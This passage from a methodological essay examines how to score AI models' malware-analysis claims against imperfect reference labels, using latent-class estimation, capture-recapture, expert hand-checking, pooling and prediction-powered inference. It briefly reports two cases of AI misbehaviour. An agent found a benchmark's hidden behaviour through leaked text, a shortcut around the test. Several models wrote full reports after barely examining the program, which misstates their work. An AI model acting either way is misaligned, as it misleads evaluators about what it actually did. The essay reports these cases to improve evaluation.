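The copy finds half as many true techniques as the model and is no more precise, yet both of its apparent scores are much higher. The last row may matter more in practice. If a developer extends the copy to find 400 more techniques, all of them real, its true recall doubles and its true precision rises, but its apparent precision falls from 100% to 55%. A developer who trusts the apparent score would undo the improvement.

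The model's errors and the reference's errors can also be related without any copying. Suppose half of 1,000 true techniques are in packed files. The model finds 95% of the techniques in ordinary files and 65% of those in packed files, while the reference contains 70% and 10%. The overall averages are still 80% for the model and 40% for the reference. But both do better on ordinary files, so they share 365 true techniques instead of the 320 expected if their errors were independent. Apparent recall rises from 66% to 75%, and apparent precision from 33% to 37%. A difficult file can defeat a test and its reference at once even when they work by different mechanisms, which is the case where Sherwin considers independence a reasonable assumption. It therefore helps to score packed and unpacked files separately.

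If we assume nothing about how the errors are related, the same model and reference could share anywhere from 200 to 490 techniques. The model's apparent precision could then range from 20% to 50%, and its apparent recall from 41% to 100%, while its true scores stay the same. The low end is possible when the reference tends to catch the techniques the model misses, as when a sandbox records the behavior of code that static analysis cannot reach.

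### Combining references

A second reference can make up for gaps in the first. An evaluator can take the union of the two, or the intersection, which keeps a label only if both sources have it. Suppose a second reference has the same accuracy as the first, and that all the errors are independent:

| Reference | True labels | False labels | Model's apparent precision | Model's apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
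| One source | 400 | 90 | 33% | 66% |
| Union of two | 640 | 179 | 53% | 63% |
| Intersection of two | 160 | 1 | 13% | 80% |

Scoring against the union of the two label sets brings measured precision closer to the true 82%, but the union includes the false labels of both sources. The intersection has almost no false labels, so recall measured against it is accurate, but precision is meaningless. An evaluator with two references could reasonably measure recall on the intersection and use the union only to decide which claims to check first.

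These figures depend heavily on the two sources being independent. Researchers have studied this most closely for antivirus products, whose verdicts on the same file they often combine. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 93 papers that explained how they used VirusTotal's results. Fifty of them took the union of the products' detections, treating a file as malicious if any one product did.

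Zhu and colleagues scanned 14,423 files daily for about a year with 65 antivirus products. In one group of six, which includes ESET, BitDefender and G DATA's product, pairs of products gave nearly identical sequences of verdicts on 98% of the files on average, so six votes from this group are little more evidence than one.

One study tested antivirus products on files known to be malicious or harmless. It used two commercial obfuscation tools to make 120 malware files from four ransomware programs and 80 harmless files from two ordinary programs. About a quarter of the products flagged more than 70% of the obfuscated harmless files, apparently because they treated obfuscation itself as a sign of malware. Labeling a file as malware when a minimum number of products flagged it worked well with a minimum somewhere between 2 and 15, as long as the harmless files were not obfuscated. When they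 were, precision exceeded 95% only if the minimum was roughly 45 to 55 products, and the method then caught about half of the malware.

Six original programs are too few to establish exact rates, but the mechanism is clear enough. Adding votes removes mistakes that products make separately but reinforces mistakes they share. *AndroTruth* (2025), a benchmark of Android malware with labels from expert reports, raises the same concern about tools that combine antivirus family names.

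### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

An evaluator can try to estimate how reliable each source is from the sources' agreements and disagreements alone, instead of weighting all sources equally. Statisticians call this latent-class analysis because the true answer is a hidden, or latent, class.

Expectation–maximisation often starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate each source's error rates, then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be true, giving more weight to sources that seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

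With three sources, each label has eight possible patterns of yes and no. The shares of the patterns add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. If the sources make errors independently of each other, there are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, and a sensitivity and specificity for each source. The problem can then be solved. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a fuller model that allows for shared errors by adding two unknowns for each pair of sources, for a total of thirteen. Seven numbers can't determine thirteen unknowns, so the researcher has to assume some of the values.

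*Better Malware Ground Truth* (Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, 2015) applied this approach to antivirus verdicts and evaluated it on 279,327 files that first appeared on VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. Its weighted estimates matched later-derived labels more often than any rule requiring a fixed number of detections. According to *Maat* (2020), a later work on labelling Android apps, the method assumes that consistent scanners are more likely to be right than erratic ones. Zhu and colleagues object that Kantchelian's team had no verified truth for its malware and assumed an independence between scanners that does not hold. Scanners that share an error look consistent, so the method can overrate their accuracy.

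Du, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, dropped two of the earlier assumptions, about the share of malicious files and the typical error rates of products. They still assumed that errors are independent and that each product has the same error rates on every file. In their simulations, both methods worked well when products were wrong 10% to 20% of the time, but the earlier method could fail badly at error rates of 40% to 50%. With 35 products and a true malicious share of 0.2, it was off by about 0.8, an estimate that nearly every file was malicious.

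Du and colleagues then applied their own method to 9.4 million files and 47 products, and estimated that the majority vote was correct with probability 1. The method used no verified labels, and this certainty follows from its assumption that the products err independently. If 47 products made unrelated mistakes and most were better than chance, a majority of them would almost never be wrong.

They had removed two products because each came from the same vendor as another product. They kept both Microsoft and McAfee, which Zhu and colleagues later placed in a group of four products whose verdicts, compared in pairs, were nearly identical on an average of 97% of files. Du and colleagues' estimate of Kaspersky's false-positive rate also depended on the choice of products. It was 5.8% when they used only four popular products and 18.7% when they used all 47. They treat the higher figure as the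 true one, but Kaspersky may have been right about some files that most products missed, and the method would count those detections as errors.

Behaviour labels are even harder because the sources record different things. If capa lists capabilities and a sandbox lists observed behaviour, the hidden "truth" that the method estimates is some mixture of the two. Shared errors can also make the method overrate the wrong source. For example, Magpie's false keylogging label appears both in the sandbox output and in the analyst's report, which copied it. If capa correctly has no such label, the method would see two sources against one, treat keylogging as probably true, and lower its estimate of capa's accuracy.

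### Estimating what both lists missed

Latent-class models estimate how accurate each source is, while capture–recapture estimates the total number of true techniques, including those that no source found. Ecologists use capture–recapture to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and return them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish.

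In the TTPDetect pair, the expert reports are the second catch. TTPDetect had found 6 of their 7 techniques, so it presumably found about six-sevenths of all the techniques. It has 27 confirmed techniques, which gives a total of

27 × 7 / 6 = 31.5.

A common adjustment for small numbers, (27 + 1)(7 + 1)/(6 + 1) − 1, gives 31. If there were 31 or 32 techniques in total, three or four would be missing from both lists. TTPDetect's true recall would be about 86%, and the reports would contain about 22% of the techniques.

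The estimate is very rough because it rests on only seven reported techniques. A 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 7 runs from 42% to more than 99%, so the total could be from 28 to about 64. If the reviewers wrongly accepted any of the 27, the estimate is too high by roughly the same proportion.

The larger difficulty is that analysts and models probably find the same techniques easy. Both lists are likely to include an obvious web connection and miss a well-hidden routine, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Earlier publications could have the same effect. Xuan and colleagues chose these two samples partly because both families first appeared after the models' training cutoffs, but NCSC describes the downloader as a variant of malware that Talos and Palo Alto Networks had already documented. If Claude had learned about those relatives in training, its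 list would overlap with the analysts' list more than it would if the two examinations were independent.

The estimate is too low for Magpie, which has eight capabilities. The plain sandbox run recorded four of them, and the older capa rules found the same four plus self-deletion. The estimated total is 4 × 5 / 4 = 5, which would mean that capa had found everything, but both sources missed three capabilities, including password theft.

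Capture–recapture overestimates the number of techniques when the two sources specialise in different behaviour. Petingola and colleagues found that hand-written capa rules and Falcon Sandbox agreed on very few labels. If two such sources correctly listed 20 and 15 techniques for a single file, with only two in common, the formula would give 150 techniques (20 × 15 ÷ 2). Evaluators can therefore use capture–recapture to argue that techniques are probably missing, but not that a list is complete.

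### Reporting three counts

Each of these corrections depends on assumptions that evaluators can rarely test with proxy labels alone. Instead of forcing every claim into right or wrong, an evaluator can sort the claims into three groups:

- **Confirmed**: code or a log entry from this sample shows that the claim is true.
- **Contradicted**: evidence from the sample conflicts with the claim. For example, the function that the model cites may belong to a standard library, or it may scramble text where the model claimed encryption.
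- **Undecided**: the available evidence does not settle the question.

A claim with no matching label is undecided until somebody finds evidence for or against it, and a claim that matches a label still needs evidence. For example, anyone who checked the text box behind Magpie's keylogging label would find that it contradicts the label. If there is no time to check the matches, the evaluator should publish them as "matched, unchecked" and not count them as confirmed.

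If K claims are confirmed, X contradicted and U undecided, precision lies between

K / (K + X + U)  and  (K + U) / (K + X + U).

The model that made ten claims about Magpie got seven right. Suppose the evaluator has only the analysts' report, which backs five of Magpie's capabilities with code and states that Magpie does not encrypt files. The report confirms five of the claims and contradicts one. The other four are undecided, though two are true and two are false. The evaluator can therefore conclude only that precision is between 50% and 90%, a range that includes the true figure of 70%. A conventional script would count the undecided claims as wrong and report precision as exactly 50%.

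For the TTPDetect pair, the reports alone confirm 6 claims and leave 24 undecided, so precision could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Reviewers then confirmed 27 of the 30 claims and did not accept the other three. Xuan and colleagues do not say whether the reviewers found evidence against those three or found no evidence for them. Precision is 90% if all three were false, and could be higher if any were unsettled.

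Scoring undecided claims separately also avoids rewarding omission and padding. If undecided claims count as errors, a developer can raise the score by making the model leave out true behaviour that analysts seldom write down. If they count as correct, the developer can raise it by making the model add claims that nobody can check. How these claims are counted can matter a great deal when comparing systems, as it did for Malaika and Claude Code on the GolfSpy sample.

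An evaluator should report recall separately and name the reference. "TTPDetect found 6 of the 7 techniques that the researchers kept from two expert reports" is much more informative than "recall 86%". The evaluator should also check the labels that the model missed, because some may be false or belong to a different file. A single F1 score would hide that precision here rests on 30 reviewed claims and recall on only seven labels.

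When two models' precision ranges overlap, the evaluator can't yet tell which model is more precise. A model with 50% of its claims confirmed and 40% undecided could be better or worse than one with 65% confirmed and 5% undecided. Experts can find out which is more precise by checking a sample of each model's undecided claims, and they should spend most of their time on the first model's.

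## Building a hand-checked subset to correct the scores

Experts don't have time to check every claim a model makes, but a few hundred decisions on randomly chosen claims are enough to estimate its precision. The same decisions show how often each proxy label is wrong. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose samples by family, date and packing, and keep only one file from each group of near-duplicates.
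2. Unpack the packed files, and record which ones resist.
3. Collect the labels that the sandbox, capa and the analyst reports give for each hash.
4. Pool these labels with the claims of every model under test, and merge the ones that mean the same thing.
5. Rewrite every claim in the same plain form, shuffle the list and remove any sign of where each claim came from.
6. Have two experts separately mark each claim as confirmed, contradicted or undecided, citing a code address or a recorded event.
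7. Publish how often they agreed, then let them settle disputes by going back to the evidence, with a third expert if necessary.
8. Publish every decision, including the undecided claims.

Checking extra files of a rare kind gives the evaluator enough claims to estimate a model's precision on them, but the average then has to weight each kind by its share of all the model's claims. Suppose packed files supply 20% of a model's claims and half of the checked ones. If experts confirm 60% of the checked claims about packed files and 85% of the others, the plain average is 72.5%, but the model's estimated precision is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 85%, or 80%.

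Files that nobody can unpack cause a worse problem, because the model probably did badly on them too. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that every method tested gives biased answers in this situation, including the simple average of the checked cases. The evaluator should keep these files in the count and mark the claims about them as undecided.

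### Pooling and the model that arrives late

Pooling comes from research on search engines, where nobody can judge every document for every query. Assessors judge only the documents that at least one competing system returned, and the rest count as irrelevant. A system that joins later may lose points for returning good documents that nobody has judged.

Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured how missing relevance judgments affect the ranking of 11 search systems on four collections. For one family of systems at a time, they treated the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order, 18 of them on two of the collections. Judging those documents corrected all 19.

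The same thing can happen with Magpie, which has eight capabilities. Suppose the pool holds only the plain sandbox run and the first model's ten claims, and experts confirm seven capabilities. A second model then names all eight, including self-deletion. If the evaluator doesn't add self-deletion to the pool, the second model's precision is 7/8, although all its claims are correct. Once experts confirm self-deletion, its precision rises to 8/8, and the first model's recall falls from 7/7 to 7/8.

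Every new model needs a new round of checking, and the evaluator then has to recompute recall for every model. Precision for the older models stays the same, since it depends only on their own claims. The more the models' claims overlap, the less extra checking is needed. In Nelson and colleagues' search experiment, pooling saved 66% of the judgements that separate evaluations would have needed, but the judge was GPT-4.1, and expert time costs far more.

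Pooling also can't reveal capabilities that every tool and model missed. Experts can look for these by fully analysing a few of the samples before they see the pool.

### Why experts should not read the model's explanation

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) provides the closest evidence on how reverse engineers handle model output. Its 24 experts and 24 novices each analysed two programs in IDA Pro, one with a language model's help and one without. With help, novices understood the programs about as fast as experts did. The experts gained almost nothing, though they rated several features as useful.

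Ten of the 48 write-ups from assisted sessions described the program wrongly, as did ten of the 48 from unassisted sessions. But only assisted participants described things that did not exist. Three reported a buffer overflow, a kind of memory error, that the model had suggested. Each spent more than three times the average time on the function in question, so they had not accepted the suggestion carelessly. The participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models probably produce fewer such errors.

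Studies outside security find larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases. The review reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

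Malware claims are slow to check, which probably makes reviewers more likely to defer to the AI. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

This can inflate a model's score directly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled text, some with a model's suggestions in view. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident, but did not work faster. Grading the model on the resulting labels raised its F1 by as much as 0.56 for some labels. The tasks were subjective, so the effect should be smaller where annotators can settle the question by checking the code. Paying for careful work may not help. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), bonuses for the best annotators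 made no meaningful difference, and annotators who liked AI left more of its errors uncorrected.

A fluent report is also weak evidence that a model examined the program. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the two programs from the NDSS study. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made at most two useful tool calls but still wrote a full report. All 12 of those runs used open-weight models.

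The expert should therefore see the claim and the address it cites, as in the fast16 benchmark, but not the explanation or the model's name. The address saves hours of searching, but it also directs the expert to the code that makes the claim look best, so the expert should check how the program reaches that code.

Evaluators can plant false claims to measure how often their experts accept them. They might take a true claim about one sample and attach it to another that a colleague has fully analysed, so they can be sure it is false there. Suppose the experts confirm 80% of the AI's claims and accept 3 of 30 planted ones. If they also confirm every true claim, the AI's precision is (0.80 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 78%. Thirty planted claims give only a rough acceptance rate, but a high rate would be a reason to repeat the checking.

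#### How much agreement to expect

Experts agree more when they answer narrow questions than when they list techniques freely. Two researchers graded the 96 write-ups in the NDSS study against fixed checkpoints, such as whether a write-up mentions a particular algorithm, and agreed on 753 of 768 points. Checking a claim against code is harder than checking whether a text mentions something, so malware evaluators should expect less agreement.

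The choice of experts also matters. On the first of the two programs, the ten best performers recovered an average of 6.7 of seven facts, while the middle 28 averaged 4.2. Doria and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 came within one point of the best ten on both programs and took about 11 minutes for each. An ordinary reverse engineer who can't find the evidence for such a model's claim may have missed it, so the claim should be marked "undecided". A mark of "contradicted" should require evidence against the claim.

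### How many claims to check

If experts check n randomly drawn claims and confirm a share p, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the experts check 200 claims and confirm 80% of them, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so precision probably lies between 74% and 86%. To halve the margin, they would have to check 800 claims. If each decision takes 20 minutes, which is only a guess, two experts who each judge all 200 claims need about 133 hours in total.

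That formula assumes that the claims are independent, but claims about one sample tend to be right or wrong together. If the model misreads how a program stores its text, several claims fail at once. With m claims from each sample and a correlation r between them, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). For r = 0.2:

| How the evaluator draws 200 claims | Margin | Equivalent number of independent claims |
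|---|---|---|
| One from each of 200 samples | 5.5 points | 200 |
| Two from each of 100 samples | 6.1 points | 167 |
| Ten from each of 20 samples | 9.3 points | 71 |

Having the expert check two to four claims per sample seems a sensible compromise. Checking ten would make fuller use of the time spent unpacking and understanding the file, which happens only once per sample, but most of the extra decisions would add little information.

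Comparing two models takes more hand-checked claims than scoring one. If experts confirm 80% of 200 independent claims from one model and 75% of 200 from another, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance how many claims to check, because an ordinary margin of error isn't reliable if they keep checking until the result looks good. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points to confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the evaluator looks at the result.

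### Joining a few checked claims to many proxy labels

Experts may check 200 claims while proxies cover 10,000. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It takes the average of the proxy over the unchecked claims and corrects it by the average error that the experts found. Let Y be 1 if the experts confirmed a claim and 0 otherwise, and let Ŷ be 1 if the proxy supports it and 0 otherwise. The estimate of precision is

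λ × (average of Ŷ over unchecked claims) + average of (Y − λŶ) over checked claims,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the proxy counts. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the proxy is biased.

Suppose a model made 10,000 claims, and experts checked a random 200 of them and confirmed 160, or 80%. A second model judges every claim by reading the cited code. It accepts 148 of the 160 confirmed claims and 4 of the other 40, or 76% of the checked claims, and it accepts 74% of the 9,800 unchecked ones. The judge's figure for the checked claims is 4 points below the experts', so the corrected estimate is 74% plus 4 points, or 78%.

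The evaluator could instead use matches with capa and sandbox labels. Suppose the labels match 64 of the 160 confirmed claims and none of the other 40, so they match 32% of the 200 hand-checked claims. Suppose they also match 30% of the unchecked claims. The correction is now 80 − 32 = 48 points, and the estimate is again 30 + 48 = 78%.

| Method | Estimated precision | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 checked claims alone | 80% | 5.5 points |
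| With the judge, full weight (λ = 1) | 78% | 4.0 points |
| With the judge, best weight (λ = 0.71) | 79% | 3.6 points |
| With tool matches, full weight (λ = 1) | 78% | 7.0 points |
| With tool matches, best weight (λ = 0.29) | 79% | 5.2 points |

At the best weight, the judge narrows the margin as much as about 280 extra checked claims would, because the evaluator would need roughly 480 to get the same margin from experts alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this the effective sample size. The tool matches add almost nothing, and at full weight they make the estimate less certain than leaving them out would. According to Song and colleagues, when few cases are checked, a proxy at full weight helps only if its variance is less than twice its covariance with the truth. Here the variance of the tool matches is 0.22 and twice the covariance is 0.13.

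Ten thousand capa and sandbox matches therefore do little to sharpen a precision estimate, because they miss too many true claims. A careful automated judge is more promising. Doria and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to grade 630 write-ups on seven points each, and had three people audit 200 of its 4,410 decisions. The auditors' chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.76, and the grader matched their consensus in 94.5% of cases. But the grader only had to decide whether a text contained a known fact, and a judge that has to read malware code will make more mistakes.

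The two conditions that matter most in practice are that experts check a random subset of the claims the score covers, and that nobody uses the checked claims to train or tune the judge. Song and colleagues call such reuse double-dipping. It makes the judge look more accurate than it is on new claims, so the correction is too small and the margin too narrow. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's prompt after seeing where it disagreed with the experts needs a fresh set of checked claims.

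Evaluators who use predicted labels still need experts to check enough claims. If they treat these labels as true ones when planning a study, they will check too few claims by hand, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

### Stronger anchors for the proxies

Experts take a lot of time to judge real samples and leave some claims undecided. Evaluators can also run capa or a sandbox on programs whose behavior is known from another source, and see how often the tools are right.

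#### Leaked source code

Xuan and colleagues labelled 210 function–technique pairs from 18 leaked projects, covering 122 functions and 42 techniques. Each label needed evidence in the source code, and the labellers settled disagreements by discussion. Compiling keeps the boundaries between functions, so they could carry each label over to the stripped binary.

These labels can also establish that a technique is absent, which proxies rarely can. Xuan and colleagues took the 14 techniques that appeared at least five times and asked about each one for 181 functions, including 59 that had no technique. Of the resulting 2,534 yes-or-no questions, 140 have the answer yes. An evaluator with labels like these could run capa on the same binaries and measure its sensitivity and specificity, which the correction formulas need and evaluators usually have to guess.

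The collection is lopsided, however. Four of the 18 projects supply 101 of the 210 pairs, and six are Linux botnets. All 18 are written in C or C++, so they can't show how well capa works on Rust or Go programs. The researchers compiled the programs themselves, without the packing that protects much malware in circulation. Leaked code is also public, so a model may have seen it in training. This could inflate the model's score, but it doesn't affect a measurement of capa.

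#### Programs written for the test

Experts can avoid the training problem by writing new programs and keeping them private, as in SRE-Bench. Its 19 programs average about 16,900 lines of code, and experts spent more than 5,000 hours building them, the protection software and the graders. At ten hours per sample, the same time would be enough to fully analyze 500 real malware files.

Four of the programs imitate malware. Each is a harmless Linux program that simulates six kinds of behaviour in a sandbox, such as encrypting files and contacting a server. The model has to write a cleanup tool. The grader infects a machine, runs the tool and awards a point for each behaviour the tool permanently removes without damaging ordinary files. The test is demanding and leaves no doubt about the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.06 out of 6 on the malware programs, against 3.69 on the whole benchmark, while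 GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.72.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* shows why new code is worth the effort. When the team changed about 200 lines of an existing compression program, both models tested solved the task in every configuration, taking around ten minutes and costing two or three dollars. Private code still needs checking for shortcuts. An early version of one program contained the internal name of a hidden behaviour as readable text, and an agent found the behaviour by searching for that text.

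The four malware programs reflect one team's habits and include only behavior that a grader can verify. They have no dead servers and no leftover code from earlier versions. The team withholds the binaries, so other evaluators can have models tested on them but can't use them to measure capa. To do that, they would have to write small programs of their own, as Apostolopoulos and colleagues did.

#### Facts that a script can confirm

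Real malware contains some answers that a machine can check. Many samples carry an encrypted configuration with their servers' addresses, and packed files contain a payload. If a model writes a script to extract either one, the evaluator can run it.

In G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an experienced analyst found that reports from models still had frequent mistakes in key points, including network addresses and the places where malware installs itself, after five rounds of automatic verification. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each took 30 minutes to write a working decryption script for a sample that had taken the analyst about six hours. G DATA warns that a script might print an invented server address, so someone has to read the code. Running the script on a second sample from the same family, with a different configuration, is another good check.

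Addresses that a model only reports need the same suspicion. GPT-5.1-mini called a document clean but flagged a "very suspicious domain" in it. The domain belonged to the makers of the analysis tool, which prints their web address at the top of its output.

Extraction scripts can verify only a small part of an analysis. An analysis can give the correct server address but omit or misstate what the malware sends there or which commands it carries out, and some samples have no configuration to extract.

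| Anchor | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert decisions on a random subset | Whether particular claims about real samples are true | Capabilities that nobody claimed, and files that nobody could unpack |
| Leaked source | Which functions implement which techniques, including none | Packed files, newer languages and malware that never leaked |
| Purpose-built programs | Every behaviour the authors put in | The disorder of real malware, and its servers |
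| Extraction scripts | Payloads, configurations and server addresses | What the program does with them |

An evaluator with a limited budget should probably start with the expert decisions, because only they cover the claims and samples being scored. Extraction scripts take little work to add. Leaked or purpose-built programs are most useful to someone who plans to use the same tools in several evaluations.

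### What a published evaluation must state

Readers can judge a score only if the publication gives them the following:

- The hash, family, first-seen date and packing status of every sample, with the rules for choosing samples and removing near-duplicates.
- Which question the labels answer: what the code can do, what it did in a recorded run, or what happened in an attack.
- The source of each label, with the versions of the capa rules, the sandbox and ATT&CK, and whether anyone had unpacked the file first.
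- Everything the model received, including tools, network access and earlier reports, and the results of the independence tests.
- How many runs the model refused or failed to finish. In the public test of SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 82% of the programs that produced a gradable result, but only 57% of all 262.
- The matching rule, including how it treats parent techniques and half-right answers, and whether the evaluators fixed it before they saw any answers.
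- Which models and tools contributed to the pool, and whether experts checked the new claims of models that joined later.
- Who the experts were, whether they had helped to build a system under test, what they saw next to each claim, and how often they agreed before discussion.
- The numbers of confirmed, contradicted and undecided claims for each model, and recall with the name of the list behind it.
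- The margin of error, how it allows for several claims from one sample, and when the evaluators decided to stop checking.
- The individual decisions with their addresses or log entries, so that others can correct them.
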